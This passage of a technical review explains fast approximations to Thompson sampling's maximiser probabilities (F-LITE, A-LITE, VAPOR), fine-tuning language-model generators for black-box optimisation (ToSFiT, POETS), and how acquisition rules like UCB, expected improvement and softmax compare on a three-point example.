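For two independent points, the correct formula divides the difference in means by √(σ1² + σ2²). This is smaller than F-LITE's divisor, so F-LITE's estimates are always closer to one half. When both standard deviations are 0.4 and the means differ by 0.2, F-LITE gives the point with the lower mean a probability of 40 per cent, while the correct value is 36 per cent. If the two values have a correlation of 0.9, the correct probability falls to 13 per cent, but F-LITE still gives 40 per cent.

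### How A-LITE differs

A-LITE, the accurate version, treats the best rival's value as random and approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same quartiles, q1 and q3. These are the levels below which the value falls with probability 25 and 75 per cent. The Gaussian has mean (q1 + q3)/2 and standard deviation (q3 − q1)/1.35.

Finding these quartiles separately for every point's rivals would again take work proportional to k². A-LITE instead fits one Gaussian to the maximum of all the points. For each point a, it then removes a's contribution by dividing that Gaussian's distribution function by a's own, and fits a second Gaussian to the result.

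The division can fail when a's standard deviation is smaller than that of the fitted maximum. A-LITE therefore uses the smaller of the two standard deviations for the maximum, which can make the estimate for a much too low. To compensate, it also computes an estimate directly from the first Gaussian. This estimate tends to be too low as well, so A-LITE keeps the larger of the two, then rescales all the estimates to add up to 1. Its running time grows with the number of points at the same rate as F-LITE's, but A-LITE is slower in practice.

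In the three-point example, A-LITE gives 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, which is worse than F-LITE. The fitted maximum has a standard deviation of 0.22 and point A's is 0.1, so this is the case where the division causes trouble. Fitting a Gaussian directly to each point's rivals would give 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. The Gaussian rival is therefore a good approximation here, and the shortcut causes most of the error.

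### VAPOR and the variational objective

A different route to approximate probabilities starts from the expected maximum. It comes from O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, who were looking for a good way to choose arms. The expected maximum is a weighted average over the arms:

E[max f] = Σ w_a E[f_a | a is the maximiser]

The conditional expectations are hard to compute, but they cannot be arbitrarily large. O'Donoghue and Lattimore show that learning that an event of probability p has happened can raise the expectation of a Gaussian quantity by at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)), however the two are related. Applying this to each arm gives

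E[max f] ≤ Σ w_a (μ_a + σ_a √(2 ln(1/w_a)))

The inequality also holds for correlated arms. Since the true w_a are unknown, O'Donoghue and Lattimore choose the probabilities p_a that maximise the right-hand side, and draw the next arm from them. The method is variational because it finds a distribution by maximising an objective.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions with a method called VAPOR. Matching each decision separately can fail badly in this setting. In one example, an agent must move right many times to find out whether the final reward is +1 or −1, and each move slightly reduces its total reward. Always moving right and stopping at once are each the best plan with probability 1/2. An agent that moves right with probability 1/2 at every step almost never reaches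 the end, and the expected number of attempts needed to get there grows exponentially with the path's length. VAPOR instead approximates the probability that the best plan passes through each step, so its choices along the path are consistent.

With a single decision, VAPOR's objective is the bound above. Tarbouriech and colleagues maximised it with a general-purpose iterative method. Menet and colleagues later found that the solution has almost the same form as F-LITE, with Φ replaced by another increasing function:

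v(c) = exp(−(√(c² + 4) − c)²/8)

A binary search again finds the threshold. In the three-point example it is 1.095, and the estimates are 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36.

These estimates are inaccurate because the bound is loose. The true expected maximum is 1.20, but the bound is 1.38 at the exact maximiser probabilities and reaches 1.41 at VAPOR's estimates. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the probabilities that maximise the bound are close to the true ones. Tarbouriech and colleagues wanted an approximation that leads to good decisions, and accuracy was only part of that goal.

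Menet and colleagues prove that F-LITE also maximises an objective of this kind:

W(p) = Σ p_a (μ_a + σ_a φ(Φ⁻¹(p_a))/p_a)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The factor multiplying σ_a is the average of a standard normal variable over the highest fraction p_a of its values. No event of probability p_a gives a higher conditional average, so W replaces VAPOR's bound on each arm with the tightest one possible. The factor is 0.80 at p = 0.5 and 2.67 at p = 0.01, compared with 1.18 and 3.03 for VAPOR. In the three-point example, W is 1.246 at the exact probabilities and 1.248 at its maximum. The exact probabilities therefore nearly maximise W, which helps to explain why F-LITE comes closer to them.

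| Method | A | B | C | Share of trials misallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0% |
| EST | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 45% |
| VAPOR | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 22% |
| A-LITE | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 16% |
| F-LITE | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 6% |

EST, VAPOR and F-LITE all rank the points by (μ − threshold)/σ, with thresholds of 1.20, 1.095 and 1.014 respectively. A higher threshold favours uncertain points, so EST ranks C first and F-LITE ranks A first.

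### Two sources of exploration

Both objectives add an exploration bonus to the average posterior mean, Σ p_a μ_a. Without the bonus, the optimum would put all the probability on the point with the highest mean.

The bonus is proportional to the posterior standard deviation σ_a, as in an upper confidence bound, so it favours uncertain points, a form of exploration known as optimism. The bonus also grows as p_a shrinks, so a rarely tried point earns more per trial. As a result, the best choice spreads the trials over all the uncertain points, whereas with a fixed multiple of σ_a it would still be a single point. Menet and colleagues call this second source of exploration "decision uncertainty" and conclude that Thompson sampling explores through both.

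The two sources are not independent. The second acts only through σ_a, so an experimenter who knew every value exactly would have no reason to spread trials. The objective therefore differs from methods that reward randomness for its own sake, which keep trying arms that are certain to be worse.

O'Donoghue and Lattimore point out that a rule based on upper confidence bounds usually needs a schedule for the multiple, whereas here the probabilities determine it. An experimenter can also multiply the whole bonus by a constant to explore more or less, which exact matching does not allow. This may help when, for example, there are more arms than rounds. Constraints are also easy to add, such as a limit on the share of trials given to an expensive arm.

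### Accuracy in larger tests

Menet and colleagues measured accuracy by total variation distance. An error of 10 per cent means that an experimenter using the estimates would send 10 per cent of trials to the wrong points, compared with exact matching. They used five kinds of posterior:

- **Synthetic:** independent points with means drawn between 0 and 5 and standard deviations between 0.5 and 10.
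- **One-dimensional Gaussian process:** functions drawn from the prior on 300 points, with 200 readings chosen by Thompson sampling.
- **Two-dimensional Gaussian process:** rougher functions on 400 points.
- **Drop-wave:** a standard test function with concentric ripples, on a grid of 625 points.
- **Quadcopter:** a simulated aircraft that has to stabilise itself, with 400 combinations of four controller settings.

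For the synthetic posteriors, the exact answer came from the one-dimensional integral. For the others, Menet and colleagues counted how often each point was the maximiser in a very large number of posterior draws, and averaged the errors over the course of the optimisation. The last column shows the error that remains if one ignores correlations but evaluates the integral accurately.

| Posterior | EST | VAPOR | F-LITE | A-LITE | Integral |
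|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 11.5% | 9.9% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| One-dimensional process | 45.6% | 37.0% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Two-dimensional process | 15.1% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Drop-wave | 5.2% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Quadcopter | 14.3% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 9.0% |

Both versions of LITE had lower average errors than EST and VAPOR in every test. The gap was largest for the one-dimensional process and smallest for drop-wave, where it was about the size of the standard errors. A-LITE's slight advantage over the integral on the quadcopter was also within the standard error. Correlation alone caused an error of 4 to 9 per cent in the last four tests, which is moderate given that neighbouring points in the one-dimensional process had a prior correlation of about 0.8.

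The entropy estimates were less reliable. For the one-dimensional process, the typical relative error was 36 per cent with F-LITE and 45 per cent with A-LITE, against 169 per cent with VAPOR and 216 per cent with EST. Even the accurate integral was off by 18 per cent. The true entropy is low late in the search, so a small absolute error is then a large relative error. For the other three posteriors that came from an optimisation, F-LITE's error was between 3 and 12 per cent.

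### Entropy search, shortlists and a very large domain

Menet and colleagues then used F-LITE inside an entropy search on 250 points in one dimension, with 50 readings and ten repetitions. A full run took 15.4 seconds, while the same search with counting took 8.2 minutes and reduced the entropy less. To keep the running time manageable, they limited counting to four posterior draws per estimate. An entropy estimate from four draws cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, while the true entropy can be as high as ln 250, or 5.52. The comparison shows that F-LITE makes a better entropy search when computation is limited, but it provides little evidence of how a search with enough draws would perform.

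The shortlist problem depends less on accurate probabilities, because only the ranking matters. The posterior mean is a poor guide to that ranking. Suppose we add a fourth point, D, to the three-point example, with a value known to be exactly 0.9. D has the second-highest mean, but it is the best only if the other three are all below 0.9, which has probability 7 per cent. A shortlist of the two points with the highest means, A and D, contains the maximiser 51 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a shortlist of the two most probable maximisers, A and B.

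In the test, Menet and colleagues used each method to draw up shortlists of every length from the final posteriors of the quadcopter experiment. They scored each method by the probability that its list contained the best setting, averaged over all lengths.

| How the shortlist was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Counting posterior draws | 83.7% |
| A-LITE | 83.3% |
| Accurate integral, ignoring correlations | 83.2% |
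| F-LITE | 82.9% |
| EST | 82.3% |
| VAPOR | 81.4% |
| Thompson sampling | 75.0% |
| Highest posterior mean | 67.5% |

The standard errors are around three percentage points, so the test does not distinguish between the six methods that estimate maximiser probabilities. All six do better than choosing the points with the highest means, which shows that accounting for uncertainty helps even when there are no later rounds to benefit from exploration. An uncertain point belongs on the list if it is more likely to be the best than a safe point that is almost certainly second.

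The largest test had 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and 800 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. LITE tracked the entropy through a whole run in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Menet and colleagues did not compute the integral for comparison because they projected that it would take 500 hours. Without that reference answer, the test shows LITE's speed but not its accuracy. The setting also favoured ignoring correlations, at least at the start, because the prior was a linear model and the points lay on a sphere. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the prior correlation between two points was only about 0.03.

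### Where counting draws is still better

Counting gets closer to the right answer as the number of draws grows, while the fast methods stop at a fixed error. Menet and colleagues compared accuracy with running time on the drop-wave test function. The fast methods reached their final accuracy with little computation, and counting overtook them only after much more. They recommend counting when enough computing time is available.

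If k points are equally likely to be the maximiser, the average total variation error from n draws is about 0.4√(k/n). The error is smaller if the probabilities are uneven. For the 625 points of drop-wave, around 40,000 draws would bring the error down to 5 per cent, close to F-LITE's. Taking that many draws is practical once per reading, but much less so inside an entropy search.

With a handful of arms, there is little reason to accept the bias of the fast methods. Ten thousand draws are accurate enough for allocating patients, and F-LITE performs worst when there are few points. A stopping rule also needs an error far below the several percentage points typical of the fast methods. Counting draws is also safer for a fine grid with strong correlations, and it works for posteriors that are not Gaussian. The published form of LITE requires a Gaussian posterior, although Menet and colleagues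 describe how it could be extended.

### Later estimators

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, combine F-LITE and VAPOR's single-decision form in one family, v-LITE. Each member uses a different increasing function v in place of Φ, with a threshold that makes the estimated probabilities add up to 1. The experimenter draws the next arm from these probabilities. Researchers have proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds with VAPOR's function. Petriconi and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for F-LITE, even though it approximates Thompson sampling more accurately.

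They also run the formula backwards. An observer who knows the probabilities and the standard deviations can recover the differences between the posterior means, because

μ_a − μ_b = σ_a v⁻¹(p_a) − σ_b v⁻¹(p_b)

In the three-point example, inverting F-LITE's unrounded estimates for A and B recovers the gap of 0.2. The inversion becomes unstable when one arm has nearly all the probability, because very different gaps then produce almost the same choices.

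*Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) derives expressions for the same probabilities in order to estimate from old records how a different policy would have performed. This estimate requires the probability of each recorded choice, which Thompson sampling does not compute. The expressions are in closed form or quick to compute for Gaussian and Beta posteriors. They also cover models in which the reward is linear in the uncertain parameters, such as a neural network with uncertainty only in its last layer.

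All these methods do some work for every point, which is impossible when there are too many points to list. For such domains, *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) keeps VAPOR's objective but trains a language model to maximise it.

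## Learning to generate likely maximisers in very large spaces

A protein made of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. That is too many for even a method as fast as F-LITE to work through. The experimenter also cannot use gradient ascent to find the maximiser of a posterior draw, because there is no gradient leading from one protein, program or sentence to the next.

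A generator is a model that outputs candidates at random, without listing them all or searching through them. The aim is to train it to output each candidate with roughly the probability that the candidate is the maximiser. Language models suit this because they build a text one piece at a time and choose each piece with a known probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so a computer can calculate it for any candidate without listing the others.

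### ToSFiT step by step

ToSFiT, short for "Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning", is the method of this kind that Menet and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains the generator to maximise VAPOR's objective from the previous section,

V(π) = Σ π_x (μ_x + σ_x √(2 ln(1/π_x)))

where π_x is the probability that the generator outputs candidate x. The sum runs over every candidate, but it is also an average over the generator's own outputs, so a small sample is enough to estimate its gradient. The procedure is as follows:

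1. Take a pretrained language model, give it a prompt that describes the task, and evaluate 16 of its outputs to set the mean and scale of a Gaussian process prior.
2. Compute the posterior of the reward from all the results so far.
3. Generate 16 candidates and adjust the language model's weights by one gradient step that increases V.
4. Evaluate one or more of these candidates, add the results to the data and return to step 2.

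The Gaussian process needs a covariance between any two texts. ToSFiT represents each text by a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and uses the inner product of two embeddings as their covariance. This is equivalent to modelling the reward as a linear function of the embedding, so the computation per update grows like d² and doesn't depend on the number of past results. Because a prior fitted to the data can understate the uncertainty, Menet and colleagues multiply its fitted scale by four.

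Generating 16 proteins took 1.08 seconds per round, the gradient step 0.21 seconds and the Gaussian process update a third of a millisecond.

### What the gradient does to a candidate

The gradient step gives each generated candidate the score

μ_x + σ_x (b − 1/b), where b = √(2 ln(1/π_x))

and compares it with the average score of the other 15. If the score is above that average, the step makes the candidate more likely, and if it is below, less likely. A candidate therefore gains probability if its expected reward is high, if its reward is uncertain or if the generator rarely outputs it. All candidates depend on the same weights, so the step also changes the probabilities of similar texts that the generator has not yet produced.

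Suppose a generator outputs the points A, B and C of the three-point example with probability 1/3 each. Their scores are 1.08, 1.12 and 1.15, so training lowers A's probability and raises the other two. As the generator outputs B and C more often, their bonuses shrink. The probabilities stop changing when all three scores are equal, which happens at VAPOR's estimates from the previous section. Even a perfectly trained generator would therefore give A a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.51.

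### The regret bound and its extra term

If the true rewards are a draw from the Gaussian process prior, the expected total regret over T rounds is at most

√(C H T γ_T) + Σ E[D_t]

C depends only on the measurement noise, H is the average entropy of the generator's output distribution, and γ_T is the maximum information gain. The first term resembles the standard bounds for Thompson sampling. O'Donoghue and Lattimore's earlier bound for the same objective grew with the square root of the number of candidates, so it is useless for 10¹³⁰ proteins. H is at most the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, about 300 in this case, and γ_T grows only like d log T with d-dimensional embeddings.

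D_t is the gap in round t between the highest possible value of V and the value that the generator achieves. If this gap stayed at 0.01, it would add 10 to the bound over 1,000 rounds, and the bound would no longer guarantee that the average regret tends to zero. The generator therefore has to start near the best distribution and stay near it. A pretrained model with an informative prompt has an advantage because it already gives most of its probability to plausible candidates.

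The case for a low learning rate is less direct. Early on, when almost everything is uncertain, the distribution that maximises V covers the whole space, including nonsense. Large gradient steps towards it would erase what the language model learned in pretraining, making it hard to return the generator to plausible candidates when the data later favour them. The bound doesn't specify how small the steps should be, and nobody can compute D_t in such a space, because that would require the best distribution over all the candidates.

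### Three tasks and seven baselines

Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with 25 random seeds each:

- **FAQ answers:** a general language model with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters answers the question of how to reset a password. The reward is the similarity between its answer and a hidden reference answer, measured with embeddings.
- **Heat-stable proteins:** ProtGPT2, a language model for proteins with 738 million parameters, writes amino acid sequences. The reward comes from a formula that predicts stability from the sequence.
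- **Quantum circuits:** a coding model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters fills in a program for a six-qubit circuit. The reward is higher when the circuit prepares a state with lower energy, according to a simulation whose details are hidden from the model.

They compared the best reward found so far with the results of seven other methods.

| Baseline | How it chooses candidates |
|---|---|
| Unguided generation | Samples the pretrained model and ignores the results |
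| Thompson sampling on a pool | Matches probabilities within 1,000 candidates generated in advance |
| Actor critic | Trains the generator on the posterior mean alone |
| Soft actor critic | Adds a fixed reward for randomness |
| Evolutionary search by character | Splices and mutates good candidates at random |
| Evolutionary search by language model | Prompts a model to combine and mutate good candidates |
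| Prompted Thompson sampling | Shows a model the past results and asks for a better candidate |

Menet and colleagues report that ToSFiT used evaluations most efficiently on all three tasks. Unguided generation soon stopped improving. The actor critic's candidates tended to become near-copies of each other, because its objective doesn't reward trying uncertain candidates. When ToSFiT evaluated up to 16 proteins at once, it needed more evaluations but fewer rounds to reach a given reward. With several gradient steps per round, it needed fewer evaluations but more computation.

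Two further experiments support the advice on starting points and learning rates. On the circuit task, results were much worse when the prompt left out the number of qubits. A generator that started from a uniform distribution produced no valid code. On the FAQ task, a high learning rate helped at first, but the search then stalled at a lower reward.

The tests favoured ToSFiT in some respects. Its reward model for the FAQ task used part of the same embedding that defined the reward, and for the circuits it used simulated physical measurements closely related to the energy. It is unclear how well the method would work with a poor embedding, and Menet and colleagues suggest learning the embedding during the search as a next step. They also tuned the learning rate for each task, and the best values differed by a factor of 100. An experimenter whose evaluations take a lot of time or money could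 not run many trial searches to find the right rate.

### A harder comparison

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, repeated the circuit task against stronger competitors, with seven qubits, an 8-billion-parameter model and 16 evaluations per round. It gave evolutionary search a population of 128 candidates, where the original test had kept only the ten best. It also added a classical evolution strategy, which mutates circuits gate by gate without a language model.

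| Best reward after | 250 evaluations | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Thompson sampling | 10.26 | 10.31 | 10.36 | 10.39 |
| ToSFiT | 10.34 | 10.81 | 11.27 | 11.58 |
| POETS | 10.31 | 10.77 | 11.39 | 11.52 |
| Evolutionary search by language model | 10.86 | 11.00 | 11.17 | 11.37 |
| Classical evolution strategy | 9.57 | 10.65 | 12.58 | 12.93 |

ToSFiT overtook the language-model version of evolutionary search only after more than 2,000 evaluations, and by then the classical method was ahead of both, even though the true reward was exactly linear in the features ToSFiT used. The classical method's mutations could never produce invalid code, however, and Menet and colleagues had tuned their rates by grid search. It also needed almost no computing time, while ToSFiT took 13.7 seconds per round. On proteins, the best version of POETS beat the classical strategy, reaching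 a reward of 92 after 4,000 evaluations compared with 72. Pretraining helps most when evaluations are scarce or when small random changes rarely lead to good candidates.

POETS itself does without a separate reward model. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the generator's divergence from a reference model. The best generator is then

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

so anyone who knows its probabilities can work out the reward function r, up to a constant. POETS trains 16 versions of the generator, each with its own random weighting of the results, and picks one version at random for each new candidate. Each version plays the part of a posterior draw. The versions share most of their weights, so 16 of them take only 7.7 per cent more time than one. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound for an exact form of this scheme, but it doesn't cover the approximation they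 run.

### Fixed pools and prompts

Thompson sampling on a pool is the simplest alternative to training a generator. The experimenter generates 1,000 candidates, computes their joint posterior and follows the probability-matching rule exactly, but can never find anything outside the pool. If one in a thousand of the language model's outputs is good enough, the pool has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. If only one in a million is good enough, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. ToSFiT can do better because training makes good candidates more common in later rounds.

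It is simpler still to prompt a language model with past candidates and their rewards and tell it to carry out Thompson sampling by proposing a new candidate. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work for programs. Software archives contain many failed attempts followed by a working solution. A model trained to predict the solution from the task and the failures learns the distribution of the solution given that history, and sampling from this distribution is probability matching.

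The argument depends on the training data containing enough such records for similar tasks, and the evidence that models behave this way is indirect. Menet and colleagues observed that the generated programs stayed varied but became less so as feedback accumulated. They also proved a regret bound, part of which comes from ambiguity in the task description and remains however much feedback there is. If a programmer asks for a sorted list of names without saying how to treat capital letters, running the code will not reveal which order the programmer wanted.

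Long searches also require much more computation, which grows with the square of the number of rounds because the model processes all the past results again each time. For a protein search of 10,000 rounds, the ToSFiT paper had to limit the list to the ten best candidates, which leaves out most of the failures. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) instead prompts a language model to write out the posterior in words and revise it as results arrive.

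### Networks trained on known maximisers

The ToSFiT paper calls its prompted baseline FIBO, but the original FIBO is a purpose-built network. Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, train it entirely on artificial problems. They draw a function from a prior, find its maximiser x* by gradient ascent and evaluate the function at random points to get a data set D. After training on many pairs of D and x*, the network can take a new data set and output a likely maximiser directly.

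Training minimises the average of −ln p(x* | D), where p is the probability density that the network assigns to the correct answer. Apart from a constant, this average equals the divergence between the true posterior distribution of the maximiser and the network's distribution. It is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so a network that reached this minimum would match probabilities exactly, which ToSFiT's objective does not guarantee.

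All the heavy computation takes place before the experiment. On chemistry problems with batches of ten, FIBO closed 87 per cent of the gap between the starting value and the best known value, compared with 89 per cent for a standard Gaussian process method. It took 0.14 seconds of computation instead of 11.6. With batches of 20, the two methods closed 82 and 87 per cent of the gap, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sutter and colleagues tested only problems with few inputs.

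*Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (Park, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 25 inputs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a likely maximiser. The paper also uses priors that are not Gaussian processes. One places the maximiser at random, builds a smooth hill around it and adds ripples that fade near the top, so the maximiser is known without a search. Another allows only functions with a single peak, a restriction that is practically impossible to impose on a Gaussian process.

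To measure the error from imperfect training, Park and colleagues first used a Gaussian process prior and compared the network with ordinary Thompson sampling. The network performed about as well with four and eight inputs and slightly worse with 16. On three standard test functions with 8 to 25 inputs, at least one of their four other priors beat earlier diffusion methods at almost every stage of the search. The main exception was the Ackley function with eight inputs, where several Gaussian process methods did best. However, the best prior varied by problem, and an experimenter would have to choose one in advance.

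Surprisingly, priors modelled on the test functions tended to do worse than generic ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the true maximum is very hard to find under a realistic prior, so Thompson sampling explores too much for a short experiment. With a less accurate prior, the search can settle on a good local peak. On problems closer to practice, their networks did best at tuning a simulated lunar lander, roughly tied with several other methods on a swimming robot, and lost to Gaussian process methods on a pest control problem.

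### Generators with a different target

Many generators for optimisation are designed to find high rewards rather than to match the maximiser probabilities. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) combines a diffusion model with an ensemble of reward models and improves the candidates by local search. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps a pretrained diffusion model as the source of valid candidates and steers it towards high rewards with a Gaussian process refitted after each reading.

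Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025), in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*, train a generator directly on the observed results, without a reward model. In one version, the generator learns to output each candidate in proportion to its starting probability times the chance that its reward exceeds a threshold. F-LITE solves for its threshold, whereas Oliveira and colleagues take theirs from the data, for example the best result so far. The choice of threshold can greatly change how often each candidate is output. In the three-point example with equal starting probabilities, a threshold of 1.0 gives A, B and C shares of 47, 29 and 25 per cent, close to their maximiser probabilities. A threshold of 1.5 gives A almost nothing, B 28 per cent and C 72 per cent.

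## How related rules choose from the same posterior

Probability matching is one of many ways to choose a point from a posterior, and two sensible rules can make different choices from the same posterior. In the three-point example, the values are independent. A has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, B has 0.8 and 0.4, and C has 0.5 and 0.8. Probability matching divides the trials among all three, while many common rules give each point a score and always try the point with the highest score.

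| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Likeliest maximiser | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 | A |
| UCB with multiplier 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| UCB with multiplier 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | C |
| Probability of improvement over 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 | A |
| Expected improvement over 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | C |

### The highest mean and the likeliest maximiser

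An experimenter who always chooses the option with the highest mean plays A and will probably keep playing it. A's value is already fairly certain, so further readings are unlikely to bring its mean below 0.8, and B and C may never be tried.

Always playing the likeliest maximiser, which Scott calls deterministic probability matching, also leads to A. With two Gaussian points, this rule always agrees with choosing the highest mean, but with more points the two can differ. Suppose one point is worth exactly 1.0, and two others independently have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1. The first point has the highest mean, but it is the maximiser only if both others fall short of 1.0, which has a 29 per cent chance. Each of the others has a 35 per cent chance of being the maximiser.

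This rule takes uncertainty into account but can still get stuck. If A were worth exactly 1.0 and B were its only rival, B would have a 31 per cent probability of being the maximiser. An experimenter following the rule would always play A and learn nothing, whereas one using probability matching would soon try B. When results arrive in batches, both rules, like UCB, spend a whole batch on one arm. In Scott's simulations the true success rates were all below 0.1 but the priors were flat, so untested arms looked better than tested ones, and both rules spent the opening batches going through the arms one at a time.

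### Upper confidence bounds

UCB chooses the point with the highest score μ + cσ, where μ is the posterior mean, σ the posterior standard deviation and c the multiplier. Papers on Gaussian processes usually write c as √β. In the example, UCB chooses A when c is below 0.67, B when it is between 0.67 and 0.75, and C when it is above 0.75.

With a fixed multiplier of 0.5, this rule can get stuck on A too. Many versions avoid this by letting the bonus for uncertainty grow while an arm goes untried. In UCB1, a standard version for rewards between 0 and 1, an arm with n trials gets a bonus of √(2 ln(t−1)/n) in round t. *Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems* (May, Korda and colleagues, 2012) explains that this growth guarantees that every arm eventually gets another trial.

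Theory tends to recommend large multipliers. Takeno, Inatsu and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-Based Bayesian Optimization with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, use the fact that N Gaussian values all lie below their upper bounds with probability at least 1−δ if

c = √(2 ln(N/(2δ)))

For three points and δ = 0.05, this gives c = 2.6, which puts C far ahead. For 10,000 points, it gives c = 4.8. Experimenters often use a smaller c, which they then have to tune.

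### Probability of improvement and expected improvement

*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* credits probability of improvement to Kushner, and expected improvement to Mockus and to Jones, Schonlau and Welch. Both rules compare each point with a threshold τ, usually the best result so far. When readings are noisy, that result may be partly luck. *B3O* (2026) gives the highest posterior mean among the measured points as an alternative threshold. The examples here use τ = 1.0, A's posterior mean.

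Probability of improvement is the chance that a point's value exceeds the threshold:

PI = Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

A scores 0.50 because half of its distribution lies above its own mean. The size of the improvement doesn't affect the score, so A comes first even though it would typically beat the threshold by less than 0.1. Experimenters can discourage such small gains by adding a margin ξ to the threshold, as in *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026). A has the highest score for margins below 0.067, B for margins between 0.067 and 0.1, and C for larger ones. Probability of improvement selects the point with the smallest (τ − μ)/σ. As with EST, a UCB rule with this smallest value as its multiplier selects the same point, so raising the threshold has the same effect as raising the UCB multiplier.

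Expected improvement is the average amount by which a point exceeds the threshold, counting any shortfall as zero. *Efficient Conditioning* (2026) gives the formula for minimisation. For maximisation it becomes

EI = (μ − τ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − τ)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density. The score is also the chance of an improvement multiplied by its average size, as in the earlier comparison of B and C. A's average gain is only 0.08, so its score is 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.04. C has the lowest chance of an improvement but by far the largest average gain.

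If the experimenter's best result so far is 1.0 and they can take one more noise-free reading, expected improvement (EI) is exactly the expected gain from taking it. That makes EI a natural rule for a chemist who cares only about the best setting found. It doesn't count what the experimenter might learn from a reading about where to look next.

*Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies PI and EI as exploitative, and UCB and Thompson sampling as exploratory. These labels describe tendencies at most, since in this example EI picks the most uncertain point and UCB with a small multiplier picks the safest.

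Unlike probability matching, UCB, PI and EI use only the mean and standard deviation at each point, which *B3O* notes is true of many standard acquisition functions. Correlation between points affects their scores only through how earlier readings changed those means and standard deviations. In the earlier two-point example, adding a correlation of 0.9 would greatly reduce the trailing point's probability of being the maximiser but leave all three scores unchanged.

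### Softmax

Softmax randomises, but it ignores uncertainty. Scott gives the probability of playing arm a as

exp(μ_a/τ) / Σ exp(μ_j/τ)

The experimenter sets the temperature τ. A high temperature spreads the trials almost evenly across the arms, and a temperature near zero sends nearly all of them to the arm with the highest mean.

With a temperature of 0.45, softmax gives A 51 per cent of trials, as matching does, but gives B 33 per cent and C 17. Matching gives B and C almost equal shares because it also takes C's greater uncertainty into account. If the experimenter tested all three points until every standard deviation was 0.01 and the means stayed the same, matching would choose A on practically every trial, but the softmax shares wouldn't change.

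Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise with the same distribution to every arm's mean and playing the arm with the highest total. Every arm therefore has the same apparent uncertainty, however many trials it has had. Lowering the temperature over time removes the wasted exploration in the long run, but the experimenter has to choose the schedule. Scott observes that under probability matching, the posterior sets the equivalent schedule automatically. But matching requires sampling from the posterior, which can take much more computation.

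### Changing the exploration in probability matching

Like matching, several other rules get their randomness from the posterior, but they divide the trials differently. The table gives the percentage of trials that each point would receive in the example, with softmax for comparison.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 51 | 26 | 24 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.45 | 51 | 33 | 17 |
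| Square roots of the maximiser probabilities | 42 | 30 | 29 |
| Squares of the maximiser probabilities | 68 | 17 | 15 |
| Optimistic Bayesian sampling | 54 | 23 | 23 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling, fair coin | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| PIMS | 43 | 8 | 50 |

The simplest change to probability matching is tempered matching, which allocates trials in proportion to a power of each point's probability of being the maximiser. As the power grows, the rule approaches always choosing the point most likely to be the maximiser.

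A single posterior draw is no longer enough, and the experimenter generally has to estimate the probabilities first. Whole-number powers don't require this estimate. For squares, the experimenter can take two independent draws, note the best point in each, and repeat until both draws have the same best point. A pair agrees on point a with probability w_a², so the method chooses points in exactly those proportions. In the example it takes 2.6 pairs on average. The method is impractical when thousands of points each have a small probability, because two draws then rarely agree.

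Optimistic Bayesian sampling corrects a different feature of matching, which is that a point can be passed over simply because it is uncertain. May and colleagues split each posterior draw into the posterior mean and an exploratory value, the draw minus the mean. For a Gaussian posterior, the exploratory value is negative half the time, and a negative value can stop the point from being chosen in that trial.

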